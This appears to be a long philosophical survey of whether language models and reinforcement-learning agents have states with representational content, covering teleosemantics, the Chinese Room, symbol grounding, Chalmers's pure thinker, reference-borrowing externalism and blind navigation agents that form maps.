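In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used teleosemantics to work out what language technology could represent. On his account, a system comes to have parts that carry information about a condition because being sensitive to that condition helps the system do its job. If we know the job, we can infer what information the system needs, and so what its states are likely to be about. Butlin accepts that such inferences are uncertain.

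Butlin's main example is a medical triage chatbot, of a kind companies hoped to build at the time. Its job is to question a user, reach a likely diagnosis, and recommend what to do. The obvious way to do this is to build up a record of the user's condition during the conversation, noting, for example, that the user has a red patch of skin on their calf or lives in the tropics. The chatbot will tend to give good advice if the record is accurate and bad advice if it isn't. Butlin concludes that such a chatbot could represent rashes even though it only exchanges text.

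Butlin contrasts this with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained to predict the next word. He argues that, to do this, GPT-3 had to represent which words appeared in which order and what usually follows them. He concludes that it could represent the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but not skin, redness or rashes. GPT-3 lacked the later training on people's judgements that companies now give their chatbots, so his conclusion may not apply to them.

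GPT-3 was good at trivia, however, scoring 64.3% on one test without seeing any worked examples. Butlin replies that likely sequences of words correlate with facts. If GPT-3 could name the king of England before John, it might have represented that John succeeded Richard I, or only that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. He favours the second explanation, partly because one would expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions too.

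People also used GPT-3 for jobs unrelated to predicting text. Butlin distinguishes an artefact's proper function, the intended performance that guided its making or modification, from the uses people find for it afterwards. Opening paint tins is not a screwdriver's proper function, however often people use one for that, because this use had no influence on how screwdrivers were made. Butlin holds that only proper functions fix content, because when we explain behaviour by what a state is about, we appeal to a disposition shaped by an earlier process of selection, and later uses played no part in that process.

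That seems right about later uses, but the inference from GPT-3's job to the contents of its states is less secure. A system may need information about one thing to do a job concerned with another. The triage chatbot tracks words in order to deal with rashes, and a text predictor might likewise track rashes to help it predict the next word. Butlin's example of the two kings shows that GPT-3 could have done its job without representing kings, but not that it actually did so. Whether training on next-word prediction can produce states about the world is partly an empirical question.

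Butlin also separates having content from having concepts. A thinker that has concepts and can think "my skin is red" and "this plant is green" must also be able to think "my skin is green". He expects triage chatbots to meet this requirement, since they would have to combine swelling with ankles in one conversation and with abdomens in another. They would also have to go beyond what the user has just typed, for instance by hypothesizing that a rash is shingles and choosing questions to test this. He adds that a chatbot could borrow many of its concepts from the people whose language it uses.

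### Frogs, pellets and indeterminate content

A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark things that fly past, including pellets. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the state that controls the tongue is about flies, but not if it is about small dark moving specks. Teleosemantics has trouble deciding between these because nearly every successful snap in the history of frogs involved a fly, a meal and a small dark speck all at once.

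Williams sets out Shea's answer, which is to ask which of these properties explains why frogs kept the habit of snapping at specks. The habit would have done frogs no good if the specks hadn't been edible, so being a fly, or being nutritious, explains why it lasted, and being small and dark doesn't. This gives a reason to think the frog's state is about flies or food rather than specks, but it doesn't settle which of the two.

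Buckner thinks that theories like Dretske's face a dilemma. If a state is about only what it was perfectly correlated with during learning, its content is definite, but it could never have been wrong during learning. If weaker correlations count, errors become possible, but too many things qualify as the content. For the green-patch agent, the strict requirement picks out green. If an 80% correlation is enough, food also qualifies, and so would the smell of food or anything else that usually came with the reward. Learning by reward responds to all of these correlations, so it does not obviously select one of them.

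Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the traditional worry about determinacy as misguided. They treat theories of content as scientific theories meant to explain how systems behave, and explanations can often tolerate some vagueness. If "fly" and "food" account for the same successes and failures, a biologist may have no reason to choose between them. This is a reasonable answer to someone who asks for more precision than any explanation needs, but it is less helpful when the choice affects what counts as an error, as the choice between "food" and "green" does. Even then, someone can be unsure which content a state has while being confident that it has some.

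### Swampman and the lucky language model

Davidson, who tied thought to communication, also invented a case that poses a problem for teleosemantics. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a living man. The copy, called Swampman, walks and talks as the man does but has no history of evolution or learning. If content requires such a history, Swampman has no thoughts, at least at first. Davidson accepted this conclusion, but many people find it absurd.

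Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a version with language models. Someone fills a new model with random numbers, and by chance these match the numbers in a fully trained model. The two models will respond to every prompt in the same way. They nevertheless hold that the new model's states have no content, because no process selected those states for anything, so there is no basis for calling some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief further training would begin to supply that basis.

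In another of their cases, a model is trained only to predict the next word but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that was further trained on people's preferences. They think the first model would have whatever contents next-word training can give. Its states would lack any content that the same states in the second model got from the further training.

On this view, probes and interventions can't establish on their own that a network's state has content. They examine a model as it is now, so they would give the same results for the trained model and the lucky one. Researchers who find a state that correlates with capital cities and causes the model's answers about them would also need to know how the model came to have it. In practice they roughly know, since nobody gets a working language model by luck. People copy a trained model because of how well it performs, so an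 ordinary copy plausibly inherits the original's history.

The case is a bigger problem for the idea that content explains success. The lucky model answers questions as well as its trained double does, supposedly without any content. A teleosemanticist can reply that the trained model does well because training favoured states that kept track of certain things, while the lucky model does well by coincidence. This reply is coherent, but someone who wants content to explain what a system will do next, rather than how it came to be that way, will see little use for a property that doesn't affect its next output.

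### Goals from designers and reward signals

Natural selection gave the frog its goals, but engineers chose what to reward in the green-patch agent. So one might object that the goal is really the engineers', and that the unit, like a stop sign, has its content only because of people's purposes.

A state's content can depend on people without depending on an interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish how a state came to have content from whether it has any now. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others passed on the word, but their thoughts are about uranium however anyone interprets them. Frogs didn't choose their goals, and an AI system's states might likewise get their functions from a process that engineers started. Nobody would then need to interpret those states for them to have content.

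A state's content can depend on whether its function comes from what the designers intended or from what the training rewarded. Suppose engineers wanted an agent that finds food, but they had no food sensor. They believed that every green patch has food, so they rewarded the agent for reaching anything green. On Butlin's definition of a proper function, their intention to make a food-finder might give a unit in the agent the function of indicating food. On Shea's account of learning from feedback, the unit indicates green, because the agent was rewarded for reaching green patches even when they had no food. Shea's account makes content depend less on what the engineers intended, so it is the better answer to someone who suspects that the agent's goals are borrowed from them.

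One might still object that nothing is at stake for the agent. Food keeps a frog alive, whereas the agent's reward is only a number that changes its connections, and the program would run just as well if the engineers had rewarded it for avoiding food. Williams notes that philosophers have derived success both from what is good for an organism and from how its behaviour was reinforced. The two usually coincide in a frog, but a simulated agent's behaviour is reinforced whether or not it is good for the agent. Someone who thinks that only living things can be better or worse off will therefore deny that the agent has goals of its own. But Shea treats learning from feedback as a source of function in its own right, alongside survival. Anyone who denies that the agent's states have content would need to explain why learning should produce functions only in creatures that also have needs.

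A researcher could also avoid the issue by stipulating the system's task and asking which states contribute to it, as the philosopher Jacqueline Harding does for language models. This is convenient for experiments, but if the researcher's choice of task determines what counts as an error, the resulting content isn't intrinsic to the system.

### States that direct action

The green-patch agent can have the goal of reaching food without representing that goal internally. Training may just have wired it to behave in a way that usually leads to food. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks what makes a state that shapes behaviour a representation of something to be done rather than a mere trigger. The title refers to Ramsey's requirement that anyone who calls a state a representation be able to explain what job it does as one.

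A heartbeat sends oxygen round the body, but nobody thinks it represents a command to do so. Ward's explanation is that the heart can produce this result in only one way. By contrast, a certain state of a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain region involved in planning movements, leads the monkey to grasp things with different fingers or from different angles, depending on the object's shape and where the hand starts. Similarly, someone who is one ingredient short of a dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. Saying that a state represents the outcome is useful in these cases because it explains how the outcome comes about in such different circumstances.

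Ward therefore proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means that small changes in the state produce corresponding small changes in the outcome. Parts of the brain that keep a person upright contribute to throwing a ball, but they don't represent throwing, because they contribute in the same general way to almost everything else the person does. A state that has always produced the same kind of grasp still meets the second condition if it would have produced a different kind after a finger injury.

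The green-patch unit is a trigger if it only ever makes the agent roll straight ahead. A state represents reaching the patch if it gets the agent there by turning, backing out of corners or going round walls as necessary. Ward takes no position on whether simple detectors represent what they detect, so a unit that is only a trigger might still describe something.

Ward's proposal conflicts with a common view of signalling games. In Lewis's game, once the players have a code, the receiver always goes left in response to signal A, and several philosophers would therefore call the signal an instruction. They think a signal describes the world to the extent that the receiver responds to it differently on different occasions. Ward replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind of content it has. If a fixed response were enough to make something a representation,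 the heart's effect on the blood would also count as an instruction.

The proposal depends on how finely one divides behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these are different behaviours, then the heart has several ways of circulating blood after all. Ward suggests that the purposes of an explanation might determine which differences count, or that two behaviours might count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. Ward acknowledges problems with both suggestions. Under the first, whether something is a representation would depend on who is explaining it.

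Flexibility of this kind doesn't require a body or a goal outside language. When Radford and colleagues held the sentiment unit in their network at a fixed value, the network wrote favourable reviews in many different words. If intermediate values produced intermediate degrees of praise, the unit might meet Ward's condition and so represent producing favourable text. Ward's account is causal, so it wouldn't matter that the network learned only to predict reviews. Teleosemanticists could adopt a version of this account by requiring the state to have the function of bringing about the outcome. They would then have to ask whether training selected the unit because it made text favourable or only because it made predictions accurate.

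### Structural correspondence

A map represents a country partly because relations on the map match relations on the ground. For example, the dots for neighbouring towns are close together. Williams considers whether the states of a language model could represent the world in a similar way. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things outside so that relations among the states preserve a pattern of relations among the things. The relations needn't be of the same kind. In a rat's hippocampus, place cells for adjacent places excite each other strongly, so the strength of excitation between cells corresponds to how close the places are.

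Such correspondences are too easy to find to be enough for content. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions. First, later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the internal states. If neurons differed slightly in colour, and their colours happened to match something in the world, the colours would represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success at its task must depend on how good the match is. The frog's success does not depend on how well its brain activity matches the asteroids, so the activity does not represent them.

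The second condition reintroduces goals, since a match can't explain a system's success unless something counts as success. To show why this matters, Williams discusses research by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick on how language models name capital cities. In some layers, the models they studied add a list of numbers to their activations, which changes a state that would have produced "Poland" into one that produces "Warsaw". Adding the same list when the model was processing other countries often moved it towards the right capital, such as Beijing for China, though in 37% of cases it had no effect. So some processing may be sensitive to a relation between internal states that matches the relation between countries and capitals.

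Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. "Warsaw" would then be a wrong answer if the model's task is to name capitals, but as good an answer as before if its task is to predict what people write. Williams follows Shea in holding that training determines the task. Next-word training rewards likely words whether or not they are true, so a system trained this way succeeds when it produces a likely word.

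Williams argues that a system that only predicts text could still represent more than words. A model could keep track of the real capitals as an intermediate step. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the facts and then adjust its answer away from them. Or it might use only relations between words. One could test this by adjusting the model's activations to fit the real pattern of countries and capitals more closely, then adjusting them to fit the pattern of words that occur together, and comparing how much each change improves its predictions. The patterns differ because people often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, though neither city is the capital. Williams's proposal improves on Butlin's inference from GPT-3's task because it offers a way to test which information the system uses to perform that task.

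### Inferential role and interpretation

Other philosophers hold that a state's content comes from its place in a network of inferences, as Piantadosi and Hill do for the word "and". A system needs no particular goal to have content of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a language model might represent "and" as fully as anything could if it learned the word's pattern of inferences from text.

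Words for things are harder, because "cup" is connected with "saucer", "handle" and "drink", and the contents of these depend on further connections. If all the connections count, changing any of them changes the content of everything. Two people who disagreed about whether cups have handles would not be thinking about the same things, and a language model would lose all its old contents whenever someone trained it further. Counting only certain inferences for each concept would avoid this, but it is hard to say which ones, because, as Shea reports, psychologists have found that people rely much more on typical examples and general knowledge than on anything like a definition.

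On this view, a system that only predicts text could have many states with content, if its steps from one state to another amount to inferences. But the view doesn't explain how any of those states comes to be about cups, since the same network of connections might fit some other set of things equally well.

Goals play a part in interpretationism, Dennett's kind of view, because we can predict something's actions by treating it as a believer only if we also treat it as wanting something. But these goals are part of the interpretation, and a system can have them whatever its history. Swampman would have beliefs from the moment he appeared, and so would the lucky language model if the trained one had any. The two green-patch agents would have the same beliefs and desires as long as they kept behaving alike.

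A text predictor asked for the capital of Poland will answer much as someone who wanted to tell the truth would, but if it is given the first page of a confused tourist's diary, it will continue with the tourist's mistakes. We can predict both responses correctly by assuming that it wants to produce likely text, whereas assuming that it wants to tell the truth gives the wrong prediction for the diary. This is a reason to say that its goal concerns text, though it may still be useful to credit it with beliefs about Poland that it uses to produce that text.

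Shea thinks that for some systems, an interpretation based only on behaviour may be all there is to say about content. These are systems whose workings don't divide into separate states with contents of their own. For other systems, he wants to explain how they do what they do. A system that looks up each answer in an enormous table could behave the same way as one that works the answers out, and an interpretation based only on behaviour would leave out this difference.

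### Content that depends on future learning

On Buckner's theory, a representation is about whatever the system would get better at indicating by learning from its own errors, if it revised the representation at all. His example is his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her history gives little reason to say that her concept was of cats alone. Buckner still thinks it was, because she would learn from the mistake.

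His proposed mechanism is prediction. A learner predicts its next sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and revises its representations to reduce the difference. If it takes a plastic decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and hears none. It can therefore detect its error without already knowing what ducks are or where its learning will end up. This answers the objection that the account is circular because the learner would need to know the content of its representation to correct it. Some revisions will make the representations worse, but those lead to more errors and tend not to last.

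The frog will go on snapping at pellets forever, so Buckner concludes that it has no content of this kind, though its states may have simpler contents that come from evolution. He contrasts the frog with ravens, which hide food and guard it more carefully when other ravens can see them. Sceptics had suggested that ravens respond only to the direction of a competitor's gaze. In 2016 Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner let ravens learn to use a peephole to find out where a person was hiding food. Later, the ravens hid food next to an open peephole while the researchers played recorded sounds of another raven. The ravens guarded the food as if that raven could see them, though they could see no gaze. Buckner takes this as evidence that ravens represent seeing, because they could connect a new cue to the same representation.

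The theory relies less on goals than teleosemantics does, because the system learns from failed predictions rather than from unmet needs such as food. But it still depends on history, since Buckner specifies that the learning must be functioning properly, and the learner starts from simpler states that already have contents from evolution or earlier learning. So the theory may not support attributing content to Swampman's states as much as its emphasis on the future suggests.

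A language model in training looks like a good candidate, because it learns from failed predictions. Buckner is wary of learning in which an outsider supplies the right answers, since the outsider would then be doing what a theory of content has to explain. In next-word training, the text itself provides the check. But every error is about words, and it is an open question whether the revisions would make a given state better at indicating cups or only at indicating how people write about them. If the model's connections stop changing after training, it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely, as the frog does. One could still ask what further training would do to its states, but the model would no longer be correcting them itself.

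## Arguments about whether content needs perception

A language model learns about cups only from what people write. Some think it needs senses, such as sight through a camera, for its internal states to have content. Others think it can do without senses if it can learn from people who have them. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that adding a camera to a computer would make no difference to whether its internal states have content.

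### The Chinese Room and the robot

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself in a locked room with a pile of Chinese writing. He can't read Chinese, but he has rules in English for matching some characters with others by their shapes. People outside pass in more characters, and he follows the rules to pass some back. Unknown to him, they have given him a story and some questions, and he is returning the answers. Nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, or for intentionality, the property of being about something.

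One response is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

This answer works better for understanding than for content. The cells in a person's visual cortex are all inside that person, and they can represent edges even if the person has never thought about edges. So if the story is about hamburgers, Searle's ignorance of Chinese doesn't rule out that some of the states involved in following the rules are about hamburgers. Searle objects that if we count such states as having content, we must also say that stomachs understand things, since digestion can be described as processing information. But a teleosemanticist can reply that the stomach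 breaks food down without using it as a source of information about something else.

The robot reply is that the computer needs a connection with the world, which it could have inside a robot that has a television camera, arms and legs, and that walks about, hammers nails and eats. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, this reply follows causal theories of reference, on which words and thoughts refer to things through causal links.

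Searle first points out that anyone who makes this reply has given up the idea that thinking is only symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules as before and understands no more than he did. Searle thinks that the robot has no states that are about anything and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

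The man's ignorance doesn't seem to matter much. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus have no knowledge of where their inputs come from or what their outputs do. If a part needed such knowledge for the whole to have states with content, brains would have no content either. The thought experiment shows that someone can pass on signals without knowing that they are about a wall, but the signals could still be about a wall.

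Searle treats brains differently because he thinks they produce intentionality through their physical and chemical powers. A program can't supply these powers, he argues, because the same program could run on water pipes. He considers a robot that behaves just like a person and whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain. He agrees that it would be rational to credit this robot with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he says that once we learned a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we should regard it as an ingenious dummy. He thinks we credit dogs with intentionality partly because they are made of the same kind of stuff as we are.

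### Content and consciousness

In 1980 Searle didn't say which powers of the brain matter, and he allowed that Martians might have them in brains made of something else. In later work he argued that an unconscious state is really about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Some philosophers go further and hold that all content comes from conscious experience.

One of Searle's arguments starts from the fact that we think of things in particular ways. A man who knows no chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O. Since water is H₂O, his reaching for the glass and everything that caused it fit both descriptions. Searle concluded that only the man's own point of view can make his desire a desire for water rather than for H₂O.

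If content depends on consciousness, goals and perception would not be enough to give a system's states content. A robot could look for cups, detect them with a camera and learn from its failures without experiencing anything. Its states would then have no content, however well they guided its behavior. Cameras and rewards would matter only if they helped to make the robot conscious, and there is no agreed way to find out whether they do.

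Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, sees little sign that consciousness plays any part in meaning. He cites experiments on semantic priming, in which a word that people never consciously saw can influence how they process a related word. Searle could reply that people are conscious creatures and that their unconscious processing of a word is of a kind that could have been conscious. That reply doesn't work for edge-detecting cells, whose activity never becomes conscious. Searle would have to say that vision scientists speak only figuratively when they say these cells represent edges, much as we might speak of a thermostat's beliefs.

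This is a serious drawback, because the idea that these cells can be right or wrong helps to explain illusions. The example of water and H₂O doesn't force anyone to give up that idea. An opponent can say that the man's desire is for water and not for H₂O because of how it connects with his other thoughts, since it leads him to look for a tap and not a chemistry set. The example also concerns exactly which content a desire has, and a state in a simple system might have much less specific content.

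### The dictionary and the senses

Stevan Harnad drew a different lesson from the Chinese Room. In 1990 he illustrated his symbol grounding problem with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up is defined only by more strings, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. A codebreaker might do better, but only because she already speaks a language and knows what people tend to write about.

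Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thought this required two kinds of representation. Iconic representations preserve the shapes that objects project onto the sense organs. Categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish members of a category from everything else, such as those that tell horses from cows. Harnad expected neural networks to be good at learning these features, and suggested joining the networks to a symbolic system that would do the reasoning.

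Only some words would need their own link to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from the description "a horse with stripes", and could then pick out a zebra the first time she saw one. But the words in the description must already have a meaning for her. On Harnad's view, a system that learns from text alone has no such words to start from.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking a word to a sensory state only links one representation to another. If a system connects the word "dog" with a stored picture of a dog, we still have to explain how the picture is about dogs. It may be about dogs because it resembles them, but then the resemblance explains the picture's content, and the word only inherits that content through its link to the picture. Much the same is true of a network that learns to put the numbers for "dog" close to the numbers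 for certain images. They conclude that sensorimotor grounding doesn't supply referential grounding.

The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that a word acquires meaning simply by being tied to something in a visual format. It may not succeed against Harnad, whose categorical representations are supposed to respond to actual horses and not just to other states. But responding to horses isn't enough either, because the disjunction problem returns as soon as the detector responds to a donkey. Harnad held that a system learns a category by doing the right thing with the right kind of thing and getting feedback when it doesn't. Learning this way gives the detector a standard of correctness, but that standard comes from what the system is trying to do or from whoever gives the feedback, since the camera supplies only the signal.

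Words like "and", which a system might master from text alone, are an exception to the rule that words need a link to things in the world. Very few words are like this, but they raise the question of how much a mind could think about without ever sensing anything.

### A thinker with no senses

The philosopher David Chalmers holds that a system that has never been able to sense could still think about a good deal. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024) argues against the claim that, necessarily, anything that thinks at a given time could sense then or earlier. Chalmers counts as sensing anything that involves input from the outside world, sensory experience, or the picture-like representation typical of the senses. This broad definition is fair to his opponents because it makes their claim easier to satisfy.

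Chalmers asks whether there could be a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a related case, a floating man who comes into existence fully grown in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna thought that the man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, because he has senses he isn't using. Chalmers therefore suggests imagining an AI system with no inputs or outputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes.

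Chalmers argues that a being that can think but not sense is possible, because we can conceive of it and nothing seems to rule it out. It would be impossible if thinking turned out to have a hidden nature that involves sensing. In the best-known proposal of this kind, Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz hold that human concepts, even abstract ones, have a sensory basis. Chalmers replies that the evidence supports this for concepts like red but not for mathematical concepts, and that Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts without such a basis. He likewise says that theories tying thought to the body, to action or to the surroundings make it plausible that some thoughts depend on these things, but not that all do.

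He then asks what a pure thinker could think about. He also considers one that can exchange messages in a language but has no other contact with the world. Its messages arrive directly, not as sounds or shapes. The table gives his answers, most of them tentative.

| Subject of thought | Without language | With language |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and logic | Yes | Yes |
| Itself and its own thinking | Yes | Yes |
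| Objects, causes and laws in general | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama, water | Only under a description | Yes, through other people's words |
| "That", for something in the surroundings | No | Only by taking up another speaker's "that", or for the messages themselves |
| Space | Its mathematical structure | Arguably no more than that |
| Red, loud, painful | At best their structure | In part, by relying on people who have the experience |

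The contents that remain without language are mostly structural. A pure thinker could suppose that there are quantities related by certain laws, or that something is causing its thoughts. It couldn't think of that thing as Obama, but at most as whoever fits a certain description. Chalmers compares its grasp of colour with that of the philosopher Frank Jackson's fictional character Mary, who knows all the science of colour but has never seen red because she has spent her life in a black and white room.

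Thoughts have content, so if a pure thinker (a being that thinks but has no senses) is possible, content doesn't always require perception. But this argument has limited implications for AI. Chalmers takes his pure thinkers to be conscious, so someone who believes content comes from consciousness could accept everything he says about them and still deny that an AI without consciousness has content. He also says he isn't offering a theory of how thoughts get their content.

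A teleosemanticist will ask what would make one of the pure thinker's sums a mistake. Learning from feedback could supply a standard, but feedback from outside is input, which Chalmers counts as a kind of sensing. Engineers could instead build thousands of different systems, examine their workings, and keep and copy those that prove only true theorems. The copies would exist because the systems they were copied from got arithmetic right, though none of them had ever received an input. If this kind of selection can give states functions, a system could have the goal that teleosemantics requires without perceiving anything.

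Language models receive input as text. Chalmers acknowledges that whether this counts as sensing depends on the definition. It isn't perception if perception excludes what arrives through someone's words. But on Chalmers's account those words make a large difference, because they can connect a system to water even if it has never seen any.

### Borrowing reference from other people

People talk mostly about things they have never perceived. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) gives the examples of Napoleon, electrons and black holes. Philosophers once tended to say that we refer to such things by knowing facts that pick them out. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many of them that this is wrong and that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, a view called externalism.

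Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because those were the liquids people on each planet had been using it for. He also pointed out that someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use the word "elm" to refer to elms. If she points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she says something false. She relies on experts to settle which trees the words apply to.

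Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts. In one of his examples, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which can't be true because arthritis affects only the joints. We still say he has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about some other ailment he calls by that name. If he had lived among people who also used the word for pains in the thigh, the same brain state would have been about something else.

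Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply externalism to language models. They argue that someone who knows Peano's name only from a false sentence about him can still refer to him, because she belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. They conclude that the important question about a language model is whether it belongs to such a community. They don't claim to have settled this, but they think chatbots look more like ordinary speakers than like ants whose trail happens to spell a sentence.

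They also describe Izzy, who has lived from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with anyone is through a screen that shows text and reads his replies from his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it competently and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that Izzy could talk about Peano. The case is good evidence that someone can refer to things without having perceived them. But Izzy is a human who badly wants something from his readers, so we can't infer from his case whether a system without intentions could do the same.

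Patrick Butlin makes a similar case for chatbots, though about concepts and not just words. He considers several accounts of how people share concepts through language, and argues that each would allow a medical chatbot to share them too. On Putnam and Burge's account, people share a concept when they are willing to let experts correct them. Suppose a chatbot describes a marker-pen drawing on someone's skin as a "tattoo", and the user tells it that this isn't what the word means. If the chatbot then changes how it uses the word, it has deferred in the way this account requires. On another account, from Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan, we track things through what others tell us about them. If you always tell me when you hear a curlew, I can keep track of curlews through your remarks. Similarly, a chatbot could keep track of headaches through users' reports.

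Butlin doesn't extend this to GPT-3, since its only job was to predict text. So on his view deference determines which concept a system has only if the system already has a job that concerns more than words. Mandelkern and Linzen don't require such a job, but they ask only whether a model's words refer and leave aside whether the model itself does. A chatbot's word "water" could refer to water even if every state inside the chatbot were about text.

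### Whether a machine can borrow the word "uranium"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't accept that exposure to other people's words is enough. They accept much of externalism but follow Kripke in holding that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They allow that a speaker can let others determine what a word means. Suppose Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, and she doesn't know which kind of bat they mean. She can still report what was said, and on their view "bat" in her report means whatever the first speaker meant, but only if she is deferring to that speaker.

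Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, because small children refer to things without thinking about reference or communities. They leave open whether a language model could have an intention that slight.

"Uranium" is a useful test because the word isn't ambiguous in the way that "bat" is, and few of the people who use it have seen uranium. A newspaper reader might believe that uranium glows green. If a chemist tells her that it is a silvery metal and doesn't glow, she will admit that she was wrong about uranium rather than claim that she meant something else by the word. We can easily credit her with an intention to use "uranium" as chemists do, even if she never put it to herself in those terms.

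A chatbot that makes the same claim may also take it back when a user corrects it. By Butlin's standard, this is some evidence of deference. But a chatbot that gave way just as readily to a user who was wrong would be following the latest message, not the experts. One would have to check whether it gives more weight to a chemistry textbook than to a confident stranger, and whether the correction lasts, since a change that disappears when the conversation ends isn't much like the reader's change of mind.

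The example of giving a borrowed name to a pet aardvark suggests another test. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has an aardvark called Uranium. If the chatbot talks about what Uranium likes to eat, but goes back to the metal when she asks about power stations, something in it is keeping the borrowed use separate from the new one. An intention to defer plays roughly this role in a person. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the chatbot has only learned which words go with which. But an intention to use "uranium" as others do requires some grasp of the word and of how other people use it, not any prior thought about uranium. Even sceptics are inclined to accept that a language model's states can be about words and how people use them.

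Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, doubt that a language model can be a member of the community. They argue that it can't form intentions of its own and can't place itself in social or physical space, so its "here" has no place to refer to. At best, they suggest, the characters that a model plays might count as members. They also hold that it is people, not words, that refer. And they point out that externalism was designed for names and words for kinds of stuff. The history of "uranium" leads back to a metal, but it is hard to say what the history of "democracy" or "love" leads back to. So even if a machine can borrow the meaning of "uranium", that wouldn't show that it can borrow the meaning of every word.

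Membership in a linguistic community seems to mean several things at once, and a chatbot has some of them without others. It picked up the word "uranium" from people who were talking about uranium, and people now learn about uranium from it, but nobody holds it responsible for what it says the way a chemist's colleagues would hold her responsible. The chatbot has a fair claim to refer to uranium if reference needs only a history of use and a disposition to follow it, but a much weaker claim if reference needs a speaker who can owe others an explanation. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* adds that inherited history explains how a model's words connect with earlier human uses but leaves the description incomplete, because that history is the same whether the model has a rich set of states for dealing with uranium or only repeats the word.

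### What exactly might need perception

People who say that content needs perception may mean any of three things. The strongest claim is that a system without perception has no content at all. Chalmers's pure thinker is meant as a counterexample, and the meaning of "and" may be another. Anyone who still accepts this claim needs to explain why sight or touch should matter to arithmetic, and the fact that human children learn to count on their fingers doesn't explain it.

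A more plausible claim is that perception is necessary for content about concrete things, such as uranium or a particular cup. Chalmers's account gives this some support, since it implies that a pure thinker with no language could refer to such things only through descriptions. But if people can borrow reference from one another, the thinker needn't be the one who perceived the thing. Martin Klaproth named uranium in 1789 after experiments on a mineral that he could see and handle, and everyone who has learned the word since then has relied on the contact that he and other chemists had. Lyre accordingly describes the causal grounding of language models as indirect. The claim then requires only that somebody has had some contact with uranium or its effects, not that a chatbot has perception of its own. However, a system that has only other people's words can't borrow reference to a particular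 cup that nobody has mentioned.

The most modest claim is that perception is necessary only for knowing what things look and feel like. Chalmers accepts something like this for red, and few people would deny that Mary learns something when she first sees a tomato. But she could already talk and think about red, as blind people can. Butlin makes the same point about action with the example of Zion Clark, an athlete born without legs, who can certainly understand a report that somebody kicked the winning penalty. If knowing what red looks like means having experienced seeing it, a camera gives a machine that knowledge only if the machine is conscious of what the camera shows.

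## Experiments on agents trained to act in simulated environments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it for successful behaviour, often in a simulated world. Most of the agents below have never processed a sentence, so any content in their internal states can't have come from words. These agents are also useful to anyone who thinks that goals determine content, because the researchers know exactly what the training rewarded.

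### Maps in agents that cannot see

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses. Each trip begins with the agent receiving a target's coordinates, such as five metres north and two metres west of its starting point. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. It has no camera, microphone or sense of touch, only a sensor that registers how far it has moved and turned. It earns reward for getting closer to the target and for reaching it. Nothing in its design or training was meant to produce a map.

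The agents reached the target on 95.1% of trips through houses that were new to them, but their routes were rather roundabout. On a scale where 100% means always arriving by the shortest path, they scored 62.9%, while an agent with a depth camera scored 83.0%. A simple rule of heading for the target and following any wall in the way scored only 46%, even with outside help in choosing which way to turn at each wall.

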